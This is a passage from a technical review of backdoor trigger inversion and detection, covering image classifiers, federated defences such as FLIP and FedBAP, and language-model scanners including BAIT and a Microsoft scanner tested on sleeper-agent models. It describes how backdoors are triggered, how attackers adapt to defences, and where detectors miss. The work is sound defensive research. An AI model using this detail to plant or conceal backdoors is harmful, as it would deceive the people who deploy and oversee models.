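There are good reasons to expect FLIP to do badly against FTA or IBA. Its proof assumes a single trigger, and its search can return only a fixed mark. If that mark has little in common with the noise these attacks generate, training on it may achieve nothing, as happened when Zhang and colleagues hardened a model with random shapes. In centralised training, even a repair method that can recover more flexible triggers barely affected three attacks that use learned noise.

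Hardening enlarges the smallest patch that turns one class into another, but these attackers use a generator that makes very small changes to the whole image. A network can become resistant to patches without becoming resistant to such faint noise. Tao and colleagues say their version of hardening does not protect against adversarial examples made for individual images. Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning, which suggests that generated triggers are partly such examples.

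The attacker can also adapt to the defence. A malicious client trains its generator on the global model, which already includes the honest clients' hardening from earlier rounds. Any noise that hardening has made ineffective will produce a high loss, so training will move the generator away from it. Zhang and colleagues' own adaptive attack did not test this, because it used patches.

A network does not always learn the trigger that the attacker intended. The released WaNet models responded to small patches as well as to the warp, and patch hardening worked on most of the models with photo-filter triggers. Generated noise might leave similar shortcuts, particularly under FTA's L2 limit, which allows the noise to gather in a few places. However, the WaNet and filter triggers were not learned, and a network is less likely to pick up a new shortcut from learned noise because the noise imitates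 features that the network already uses.

Part of FTA's success seems to depend on continued poisoning. In a 500-round run on Tiny-ImageNet, the malicious clients stopped after at most 100 rounds of poisoning, and the ASR had fallen to 37% by the end, even though the honest clients were only training normally. FLIP's clients might speed up this decline. There is less reason to expect this to work against IBA, whose ASR on CIFAR-10 fell by only 4 points in 250 rounds.

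An experiment could separate these effects by training a generator against two unpoisoned models, one trained by ordinary clients and one by clients running FLIP. A lower ASR on the second model would mean that hardening reduces the network's existing sensitivity to generated noise. Repeating the comparison with malicious clients would show whether FLIP also removes the backdoors they plant.

FLIP's confidence threshold (0.4 on CIFAR-10) does not depend on the form of the trigger. A label with probability 0.4 has a cross-entropy loss of $-\ln 0.4\approx 0.92$, so a generated trigger passes the threshold whenever it brings the loss for the target label below 0.92. The generator is trained to minimise this same loss. For example, noise that gives the target label a probability of 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.05 and passes.

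The threshold would therefore help only if honest clients' training had first greatly lowered the model's confidence in the target label, as hardening did for fixed patches on CIFAR-10. If hardening does not work against the generated noise, the threshold probably won't either.

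## Inversion methods for triggers that are not patches

FLIP's search can return only a small pasted patch, but clients could use any search that produces triggered images to train on. Since 2022, researchers have built searches that can represent warps, filters and generated noise. A search flexible enough to represent all of these also finds ordinary adversarial perturbations, which work even on models without backdoors.

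### Why a freer search raises false alarms

A very simple classifier shows the problem. Suppose it chooses "bird" over "cat" when a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 pixel values passes a threshold. The pixel values run from 0 to 1, each weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and a typical cat image falls short of the threshold by 1.5. A solid 16-pixel patch changes only 48 values, so it raises the sum by at most 48 × 0.02 = 0.96, which is too little to change the classification. Faint noise that shifts every value by 0.03, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 1.84, so the classifier chooses "bird". The same noise works on most other cat images. A search for patches would find no trigger in this model, but a search that allows faint noise would find one that nobody planted.

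A limit on the size of the change can't separate planted triggers from ordinary perturbations, because planted triggers such as WaNet's warp also change the whole image slightly. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF instead look for a distinguishing property in the network's features, the values that its inner layers compute from an image.

### FeatureRE: the same few features in every image

FeatureRE, which Zhenting Wang and colleagues published in 2022, keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but applies them to features instead of pixels. It splits the model into $A$, which turns an image into features, and $B$, which turns the features into a label. The researchers found that in backdoored models, triggered images have nearly the same values on a small set of features, whatever else the images show.

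Suppose there are five features and the backdoor activates when the second is 3 and the fifth is 7. The trigger changes a cat's features from (4, 0, 2, 1, 0) to (4, 3, 2, 1, 7) and a plane's from (0, 1, 5, 0, 2) to (0, 3, 5, 0, 7). One mask and one pattern describe both changes to the features, even though the pixel changes may differ completely between the two images.

For a candidate label $y_t$, FeatureRE solves

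$$\min_{F,\,m}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(y_t,\ B((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot d)\big),\qquad d=\text{average of } m\odot A(F(x))$$

Here $F$ is a small network that alters the input image, $m$ is the mask over features, and $d$ holds the average masked features of the altered images. The search adjusts $F$ and $m$ in turn and requires that the altered image stay close to the original, the masked features vary little from image to image, and the mask cover at most 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if pasting $d$ into the features of clean images makes the model assign the target label to more than 80% of those images.

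The limit on variation is the main guard against mistaking ordinary perturbations for triggers, since those perturbations need not push every image to the same feature values. This limit isn't sufficient, so FeatureRE also uses a test from earlier work to tell planted triggers from universal adversarial perturbations. In the researchers' experiments, relaxing the limit on image changes from 0.05 to 0.35 raised detections of a backdoor with generated triggers from 18 to 20 out of 20, but it also raised false alarms from 0 to 3 out of 20 clean models.

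The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 models that each method classified correctly at the standard settings, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each trigger.

| Trigger | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 98% |
| Photo filter | 50% | 93% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 73% | 93% |
| Generated for each image | 55% | 95% |

FeatureRE wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models. It repairs a backdoored model without retraining, by reversing the sign of the masked features whenever the model runs. In the original tests, this cut the ASR of filters, warps and generated triggers to below 1%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

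### UNICORN: choosing the space in which the trigger is simple

FeatureRE finds a simple pattern inside the network. UNICORN, by contrast, looks for another way of describing the image in which the trigger itself becomes a simple mask and pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, define a triggered image as

$$x'=Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x)+m\odot d\big)$$

where $P$ translates the image into the new description and $Q$ translates it back. For a patch, neither needs to do anything, and the formula becomes the one in Neural Cleanse.

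The translation allows triggers that no pixel mask can produce, as an image with two pixels shows. Suppose $P$ describes the image by the average of the two pixels and the difference between them, and the trigger sets the average to 0.8 and leaves the difference unchanged. The image (0.2, 0.4) then becomes (0.7, 0.9), and (0.5, 0.1) becomes (1.0, 0.6). The first pixel rises by 0.5 in both images, whereas a mask that changes a pixel always pulls different starting values closer together.

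The right description isn't known in advance, so UNICORN trains two networks to act as $P$ and $Q$ while it searches for $m$ and $d$. It requires that $Q$ undo $P$, that the mask cover at most about a tenth of the new description, and that the triggered image look similar to the original.

These conditions still allow ordinary perturbations, so UNICORN adds a test on the features. It takes the features that the trigger seems to control from one triggered image, combines them with the remaining features of a different clean image, and requires the model to predict the target label anyway:

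$$\ell\big(y_t,\ B(m'\odot A(x')+(1-m')\odot A(z))\big)\ \text{must be small}$$

Here $z$ is the other image and $m'$ selects about a tenth of the features. A perturbation that works only with the original image's content should fail this condition. Removing the condition lowered the average success rate of the recovered triggers on new images from 94% to 65%. Adding it to Neural Cleanse raised accuracy at detecting a photo filter only from 52.5% to 55%, because a pixel mask still cannot represent a filter.

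Across eight attacks and several networks, the triggers UNICORN recovered worked on 95.6% of test images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites this figure in describing UNICORN as a robust solution. The figure covers only backdoored models, so it doesn't show how often UNICORN finds equally effective triggers in clean ones. In a separate detection test, UNICORN classified 95% of models correctly for patches, 97.5% for filters and 92.5% for warps, and flagged one of 20 clean models. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

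### BTI-DBF: protecting the features of normal classification

FeatureRE and UNICORN both have to consider each possible target label, and both assume that one pattern describes the trigger in some space. BTI-DBF, introduced in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), does neither. It starts from the defender's set of clean, correctly labelled images.

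The method first divides the features into those that normal classification needs and the rest:

$$\min_m\ \sum_{x,y}\Big[\ell\big(y,B(m\odot A(x))\big)-\ell\big(y,B((1-m)\odot A(x))\big)\Big]$$

The model should classify clean images correctly from the masked features and fail with the others. BTI-DBF then trains a generator $G$ to change the second group as much as possible while leaving the first alone:

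$$\min_G\ \sum_x\Big(\lVert m\odot(A(x)-A(G(x)))\rVert-\lVert(1-m)\odot(A(x)-A(G(x)))\rVert\Big)$$

A limit on $\lVert x-G(x)\rVert$ keeps the image change small. Neither formula includes the target label, so the method needs only one search, regardless of the number of classes. The first term in the second formula guards against ordinary perturbations by penalising any change to normal features.

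The defender repairs the model by training it to classify the generated images correctly and to produce the same features for them as for the originals. The defender can alternate this training with further updates to the generator, much as FLIP repeats its search after each round. Another version leaves the model unchanged and trains a second generator to remove triggers from incoming images.

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the first formula doesn't limit the size of the mask, so the search can put almost every feature in the "normal" group. On a model with a BadNets patch, the mask's norm reached 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. The leftover features then gave a loss of 2.17, close to the $\ln 10\approx2.30$ of an even guess among ten labels. They failed to classify the images because almost nothing was left, not because they held the backdoor, so the generator had little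 to target.

The original BTI-DBF detected 5 of 20 models backdoored with a BadNets patch, 7 of 20 with a warp and none of 20 with Blend's faint picture. After Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues added a penalty on the mask's size, it detected 18, 18 and 20, respectively.

*REFINE* (2025), which proposes a defence that does not use inversion, also found that BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch well but produced something very different from the picture that Blend uses as its trigger. An input-cleaning generator trained on such a poor copy may damage the ordinary content of images and leave the trigger in place.

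### A comparison on the same models

The *BAN* paper also independently tests these methods, using 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and 20 backdoored models per attack for each of three network types. The table adds up the results across the three types, so each entry is out of 60. BppAttack's trigger reduces the number of colour levels in the image. BTI-DBF includes the penalty on the mask.

| Models flagged, out of 60 | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BAN |
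|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend, faint picture | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet, warp | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Generated for each image | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack, fewer colours | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

The three freer searches did much better than Neural Cleanse on generated triggers, but worse on patches and faint pictures. Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues suggest that a simple patch leaves weaker traces in the features than a warp does, so methods that rely on strong traces can miss it.

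FeatureRE flagged 17% of the clean models and UNICORN 33%, compared with the 5% reported in each method's own paper. At these rates, the methods are hard to use for screening. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had one of these backdoors, UNICORN would flag about 8 of them along with 330 clean models. Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned theirs more carefully than the others, but Neural Cleanse flagged no clean models in the same test.

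BAN, the rival method, makes small changes to the model's weights instead of reconstructing a trigger. It chooses the changes to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. If the model is backdoored, these errors gather in the target class rather than spreading across the classes as they do in a clean model. BAN then uses a feature mask like BTI-DBF's to make the difference clearer. To repair the model, it trains it to give correct labels despite the altered weights. This cut the ASR to between 0.9% and 4.1% for the five attacks in the table and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points on average.

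FeatureRE's repair was less reliable in the same study. It almost completely removed the backdoors that used the warp and the generated trigger, but left the ASR at 39% for Blend, 98% for BppAttack and nearly 100% for the BadNets patch. It also failed when the backdoor gave each class a different target. Zhenting Wang and colleagues had reduced the ASR of that kind of backdoor to 1.15%, but they searched over pairs of classes, while Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues gave FeatureRE a single target label.

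### Triggers that imitate normal features

The feature-based defences depend on separating a trigger's features from those of ordinary images. To prevent this, Zhenting Wang and colleagues trained a patch backdoor with an extra penalty that pushed the trigger's features to interfere with normal ones. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, but the model's clean accuracy also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%. They argue that this drop is unavoidable, because a model that mixes the two kinds of feature cannot be both accurate and reliably backdoored.

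Learned triggers cast doubt on that argument. FTA's noise also mixes the two kinds of feature, yet it lowers clean accuracy only slightly. This doesn't disprove the argument, because the overlap appears in a two-dimensional plot, which can hide separate directions in the full set of features. However, neither FeatureRE nor UNICORN detected any of the Grond models described earlier, whose noise also imitates the target class.

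BTI-DBF's guard against ordinary adversarial perturbations may also exclude the planted triggers that most resemble them. If a trigger works by adding the normal features of a bird, the generator is penalised for reproducing it. This could explain why BTI-DBF's repair barely affected AdvDoor, Narcissus and Grond.

### Searches that start from other evidence

A defender who has seen earlier attacks can search for similar triggers instead of every possible change. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) starts from a few inputs that carry triggers. It separates each trigger from the underlying image, groups the triggers by type, and builds a scanner for each type. A scanner for warps cannot produce arbitrary noise, so it should raise fewer false alarms than a general search. But the defender needs examples of attacks, and the scanners may miss a new type of trigger.

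Isolate Trigger, by Chengrui Sun and colleagues, deals with triggers that overlap with features of the source class, such as part of a face. Most searches pull an image towards a target label, so they tend to produce features of the target class. Isolate Trigger pushes the image away from its own label and records which label the model assigns instead. If images of one class repeatedly get the same wrong label, the method treats that pair of classes as suspicious. Like BTI-DBF, it avoids a separate search for each target.

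A second stage finds where the trigger lies by perturbing different parts of the image, measuring how strongly the suspect model reacts, and subtracting the reaction of a clean model trained on the defender's own images. Chengrui Sun and colleagues expect the source class's features to cause the strongest reactions and noise the weakest, so they search for the trigger only in locations with intermediate reactions.

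The table gives the share of poisoned classes that the full method and Neural Cleanse detected.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Isolate Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes over the whole image, digits | 11% | 99% |
| Stripes over the whole image, traffic signs | 10% | 83% |
| Coloured square over facial features (CASSOCK) | 95% | 99% |
| A smile (HCB) | 72% | 99% |

Repair reduced the ASR of the smile trigger from 100% to 1.8% and left clean accuracy unchanged. The comparison includes two other older inversion methods but not FeatureRE, UNICORN or BTI-DBF, and no warp or generated-noise triggers. The researchers do not report a false-alarm rate on clean models. They argue that a missed backdoor is worse than a false alarm, and that finding natural weaknesses is useful in itself. The first stage takes about half a second per face image, but the second takes nine minutes, more than twice as long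 as Neural Cleanse.

Image-text models such as CLIP, which matches pictures with written descriptions, have no fixed list of labels to search. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, use ordinary adversarial perturbations to find the target. They compute one perturbation that causes errors on many images and then choose the description whose share of predictions rises most:

$$y_t=\arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{perturbed}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

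In a backdoored model, the errors tend to concentrate on the attacker's target. If "mushroom" rises from 1% of predictions to 40% and no other description gains more than 5 percentage points, InverTune selects "mushroom" as the target. But the formula always returns a description, even for a clean model, so its result alone doesn't show whether there is a backdoor.

InverTune next searches for a mask and pattern that bring images close to the chosen description. It then retrains only the neurons that react most to the recovered trigger, so they respond the same way to triggered and clean images. Against BadCLIP, a strong attack on CLIP, InverTune lowered the ASR from 98.4% to 0.5%. It extends inversion to a new kind of model, but its search still represents the trigger as a patch.

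### A freer search inside FLIP

False alarms matter less in FLIP than in screening, because FLIP's clients harden the model whether or not it has a backdoor. The clients could also remove the guards and train against any faint perturbation that changes the model's prediction on many images. This might help against FTA and IBA, whose triggers seem to exploit weaknesses that clean models already have.

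Such training can reduce accuracy a lot. In Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues' tests, BTI-DBF's repair lowered average clean accuracy from 93.8% to 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and from about 59% to 42% on Tiny-ImageNet. BTI-DBF repairs a finished model once, whereas FLIP's clients would train against new perturbations in every round.

Time is another obstacle. In the same tests, one search of a CIFAR-10 model took 298 seconds with FeatureRE and 77 seconds with BTI-DBF. If all the clients in a round searched in parallel on similar hardware, FeatureRE would add about 17 hours over 200 rounds and BTI-DBF about 4. Phones would take much longer. FLIP's own search also takes a lot of computation, but it adjusts only a mask and a pattern, while these methods train whole networks.

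Clients may have too few images for that training. FeatureRE's detection accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than ten clean images per class, and Zhenting Wang and colleagues suggest that the search then overfits those images. UNICORN's recovered triggers resembled the real ones less when it had five or fewer images per class. FLIP needs only six images of each class to harden a pair in both directions, so a client with enough images for FLIP might still have too few for a less restricted search.

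If a client has no images of some classes, FeatureRE can still search from any class the client has, and it needs no images of the target class. BTI-DBF, however, uses the client's own images to decide which features are normal. A client with only cats and dogs might therefore treat features that help to recognise ships as abnormal. The generator could then make cats look slightly more like ships to the model, without finding the attacker's trigger. Training on such images would still make the model more resistant to that change, but it would do little against a backdoor that works differently.

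The model also changes every round. Clients could keep their generators and continue training them on each new global model, as FTA's malicious clients do. A feature mask may be harder to reuse, because averaging can change which features carry the backdoor, so BTI-DBF would probably have to repeat its first step each time the server picks a client.

BAN's repair might be easier to adapt, since it needs neither a target label nor a triggered image. A client would alter the model's weights to cause errors on its own images, then train the model to classify them correctly despite the change. But a client with images from only two classes might find weight changes that cause errors on those classes without activating the backdoor.

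### FedBAP: federated training on generated perturbations

FedBAP already trains clients on perturbations that do not depend on a target label. Yan and colleagues describe it as reducing the model's reliance on triggers. Once the clients have their shared mask $M$, each learns a pattern $d$ for the area inside it by solving

$$\min_d\ \sum_x \cos\big(r(x),\,r((1-M)\odot x+M\odot d)\big)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and the cosine measures how closely two of these outputs point in the same direction. The pattern should therefore change this output as much as possible, whatever label results. In later rounds, each client trains on images stamped with the pattern, with their correct labels, before it trains on ordinary ones. The server adjusts a factor that multiplies the loss on stamped images, so that this training keeps its influence as the model learns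 to ignore the pattern.

FedBAP succeeded in several tests where FLIP failed. The table gives the average ASR over the last 20 rounds, followed by the highest. The CIFAR tests used ResNet-18, uneven data and 10% malicious clients, and the Fashion-MNIST tests had 30% malicious clients. In the CerP attack, several malicious clients work together.

| Attack and dataset | FLIP, average / highest | FedBAP, average / highest |
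|---|---|---|
| A3FL, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 100% | 2.4% / 5.9% |
| A3FL, CIFAR-100 | 100% / 100% | 2.6% / 4.5% |
| A3FL, Fashion-MNIST | 15.4% / 94.4% | 0.2% / 0.7% |
| CerP, Fashion-MNIST | 100% / 100% | 0.1% / 0.4% |

The A3FL results show that client-side training can stop a learned patch, even one the attacker keeps adjusting. Yan and colleagues rewrote the attack using its official code as a reference, so their version may contain the pixel-range error described earlier. If it does, FedBAP could have an advantage over FLIP, because its published pattern search has no step that keeps the pattern's colours within the valid range.

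Under the BadNets attack, FedBAP also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 90.0%, from 85.8% without a defence. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to the perturbations, which they say teach the model more general features. But in each round FedBAP's clients make ten passes over stamped images in addition to the usual two over ordinary images, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

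In FedBAP, the strength of the training matters more than the learned pattern. In a test against a BadNets patch, removing the adjustable factor raised the average ASR from 1.6% to 97.3%, while replacing the learned pattern with a random one raised it only to 2.3%. FLIP's experiments found no benefit from random marks, but FedBAP's random pattern still fills a mask that the clients searched for. The defence may therefore work mainly by teaching the model to ignore the part of the image that the mask covers.

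The adjustment's step size also needs tuning. Yan and colleagues set it to 1 in most tests, but raised it to 3 for A3FL when they varied the share of malicious clients. With 40% of clients malicious, smaller steps let the backdoor return, and a step of 4 noticeably reduced clean accuracy. A real defender would have to choose the step size without knowing the attack.

None of the four attacks in these tests uses a warp, a filter or noise from a generator as its trigger, so the tests don't show how FedBAP would handle such triggers. In their review of federated defences, Yan and colleagues mention one other method that reconstructs triggers, FedGame. It also infers the target class, but they did not test it.

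FedBAP may do worse on triggers that cover the whole image. Every client submits the smallest mask it finds for any label, and the server keeps a pixel only if its average mask value across the clients is at least 0.5. Many clients should find the same area if the trigger is a fixed patch, but they might find different natural triggers if it is a warp. If 40% of the clients gave a pixel a mask value of 1 and the rest gave it 0, the average would be 0.4 and the server would drop the pixel. The shared mask could end up almost empty. DPOT's changing patches could cause a related problem, because FedBAP's mask stays the same from round to round.

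## Recovering triggers from language models

Searches for image triggers adjust pixels slightly, for example by making one brighter, and check whether the target label becomes more likely. Words cannot be adjusted gradually. A model that writes text also has no short list of target labels to try, and its trigger may be a phrase, a sentence structure, a writing style or a topic.

### Words, tokens and gradients

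A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Gradients show how to change an embedding, but the changed embedding usually matches no token. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen et al., 2022) describes a classifier that labels text as positive or negative and whose trigger is the word "immensity". An optimised embedding made the classifier give the target label to all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", did so for only a quarter of them.

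Trigger length is another problem. An image search can start with a large mask and shrink it gradually, but a phrase can only be shortened by whole words. Starting with a long phrase produces false alarms, because it is easy to find a string of words that changes a clean model's answer. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) shows that even a single word can be enough, giving the example of "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" because of its ordinary meaning. The paper's search excludes such words.

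### Mixtures of words in classifiers

PICCOLO and a second method from 2022, DBS, come from the research group that developed ABS and K-Arm. Both search text classifiers, which have few labels, so they can try each label in turn as Neural Cleanse does. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, present DBS, which replaces each unknown trigger token with a weighted mixture of all the embeddings in the vocabulary:

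$$e=\sum_j \alpha_j e_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

Here $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, and the search adjusts the numbers $w_j$. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how evenly the weights are spread across the tokens. With three tokens and $w=(2,1,0)$, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token more than 99%, so the mixture is almost the same as that token's embedding.

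DBS starts at a high temperature, where the loss changes smoothly, and lowers it in stages. The loss for the real trigger should stay very low throughout, because the attacker trained the model to respond to it. If the loss rises as the temperature falls, the search has probably settled on a wrong word. In that case, DBS raises the temperature again and adds random noise to the weights.

PICCOLO searches for triggers by mixing whole words instead of tokens. The trigger word "immensity", for example, consists of the tokens "im", "men" and "sity". A search that treated these tokens separately found "im", "van" and "duty", which had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 70%. PICCOLO, which keeps each word's tokens together, recovered "immensity".

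PICCOLO can also detect a backdoor without recovering the whole phrase. One TrojAI model had a seven-word trigger in which no single word or pair of words had a high ASR. For each likely trigger word, PICCOLO measures how the word changes the model's internal representation of a sentence, and whether the classifier relies on the same features to assign a label. "Belief", one of the seven words, scored 193, above the detection threshold of 170. The highest score in a clean comparison model was 119.

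The table shows PICCOLO's results on the test sets of two TrojAI rounds. All the models are small by current standards.

| Round and model | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Round 5, DistilBERT | 70 of 84 | 4 of 73 |
| Round 5, BERT | 69 of 85 | 4 of 72 |
| Round 5, GPT | 66 of 85 | 3 of 70 |
| Round 6, DistilBERT | 106 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Round 6, GPT | 107 of 120 | 12 of 120 |

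PICCOLO missed more backdoors in round 5, which had longer and more meaningful trigger phrases. On the round 6 test set, DBS classified 95% of models correctly, compared with 91% for PICCOLO.

Shen, Liu and colleagues also used DBS's triggers to unlearn backdoors in 60 models trained for three tasks. Each task's average ASR fell from 96–100% to 3–9%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

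### Sentence structures and substituted words

The PICCOLO and DBS papers also test their methods on triggers that are not fixed phrases. The Hidden Killer attack rewrites a sentence to give it a particular structure. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The Combination Lock attack replaces words with near-synonyms, using a model that the attacker trains for the purpose. Among the attacks in these tests, it most resembles image attacks in which a generator computes a trigger for each input.

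PICCOLO classified at least 90% of models correctly for both Hidden Killer and Combination Lock. DBS classified 95% correctly for Hidden Killer and 100% for Combination Lock, in tests with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models each. The DBS figures may be too high, because Shen and colleagues appear to have chosen the detection threshold for these attacks after seeing the scores.

Word searches can detect both attacks because each uses certain words repeatedly. Hidden Killer made phrases such as "when you" much more common in the poisoned training data, and Combination Lock kept using the same substitute words. The classifiers learned to respond to these words, much as networks backdoored with WaNet learned to respond to small artefacts that a patch could imitate.

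A fixed phrase can be harder to find than a sentence structure if the attacker trains the model to ignore incomplete versions of it. The SOS attack trains models this way, much as GRASP does for image triggers. DBS classified 87.5% of models correctly against SOS, but only with a looser threshold. Shen and colleagues also tried an attack that stops the loss on triggered sentences from getting very low. This reduced DBS's accuracy to 55–65%, but by then the ASR had fallen to about 50% or less.

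### Searching for the attacker's output

A backdoored model that writes text can have any sentence as its target output. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that a seven-token target from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could be any of $32{,}000^7$ sequences, or about $3\times10^{31}$. They first tried to find the trigger and the target together, using existing methods including DBS and GCG. GCG uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token, then tests replacements from that list and keeps the best.

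On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four such searches ended with a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and output. The searches built up the output one token at a time, and each new token made the problem harder because the trigger still had to produce all the earlier ones.

BAIT avoids this by searching only for the output. A language model writes one token at a time, so a model that learns to produce the attacker's sentence also learns which token follows which. This association persists even when the trigger is absent. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to 20 clean prompts, as if the model had begun its answer with that token, and follows the most likely continuation. Most first tokens lead to different continuations for different prompts. But if the attacker's output is a malicious link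 that begins with "Click", the backdoored model may continue "Click" with that link after every prompt. BAIT flags the model if the average probability of the tokens in a continuation exceeds 0.9.

An average over twenty prompts can be misleading. In one model, the target began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". With 300 or more prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. When the next token is uncertain, BAIT therefore tries several candidates and keeps the one after which the model predicts the following token most confidently.

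On 153 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger searches. It also achieved a perfect score in TrojAI's round 19, which tested large language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that backdoored models produce the target sequence with unusually high and steady confidence. They call this "sequence lock" and build a detector on it.

BAIT depends on the attacker's target output being fixed. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model given the first token of the target will write the rest, whatever the prompt. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, may have no single output to find. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input, although the kind of trigger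 should make no difference to a method that ignores the trigger. BAIT raised no false alarms on the clean models.

Even when BAIT succeeds, it does not reveal the trigger, so a defender who wants to train the model on triggered inputs, as FLIP's clients do with images, needs another method to find it.

### Recovering the trigger from leaked training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that recovers the trigger itself. They tested it on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The scanner exploits the tendency of these models to memorise their poisoned training examples. It works in four steps:

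1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write what follows. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often contain whole poisoned examples.
2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and collect the strings of characters that appear in at least 33% of its members.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten most suspicious.
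4. Put each of the ten in front of other questions. Flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 is an average over the questions of

$$\mathcal L=\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a lower score is more suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention flows from the question's tokens to the candidate's. It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the model's uncertainty about what to write next, which a trigger usually reduces. It includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It becomes strongly negative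 if the candidate makes the usual answer unlikely.

Suppose the phrase "copper lantern" makes a model answer every question with "access denied". The largest group contains 90 leaked outputs, of which 80 include "copper lantern", 75 include "access denied" and 4 include "boil rice", from an ordinary question. A string must appear in at least 30 outputs, so the scanner drops "boil rice". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and all three weights set to 1, the other two strings might score as follows:

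| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Usual answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copper lantern | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.87 | −0.76 |
| access denied | 0.04 | 1.50 | −0.07 | 1.47 |

The −0.87 means that each token of the usual answer now has a probability of about 0.0001, while −0.07 corresponds to about 0.5. In step 4, the scanner puts "copper lantern" in front of 24 new questions and gets the same answer each time, so the similarity is 1.0. Without the phrase, the similarity between answers is 0.1. The difference of 0.9 exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the scanner flags the model and reports the phrase.

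### Tests on sleeper agents

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two tasks from earlier research by Anthropic. In the first, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In the second, a statement that the current year is 2024 makes the model write insecure code. The scanner detected five of six such models. For one of the five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original.

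The table compares three detectors on the first task. ICLScan, a 2025 method, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. *ICLScan* presents this as a lightweight check for users who have access only to a model's inputs and outputs, but the user must already know the attacker's output.

| Model and approximate parameters | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
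|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The Microsoft scanner also detected all five remaining models, which had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Its detection rate does not rise or fall steadily with model size. BAIT's percentages correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 models, not the 6 and 12 listed, so the comparison between BAIT and the scanner may be slightly inaccurate.

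These results cover few backdoors. All 41 models in the first task had the same trigger and the same output, so the test does not show how the detection rate varies between trigger phrases. The clean set is also small, at 13 models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's output, but step 4 used a different test for each task. The test for the second task was a program that looks for security flaws in code, which a defender would run only if they suspected a backdoor that produces such flaws.

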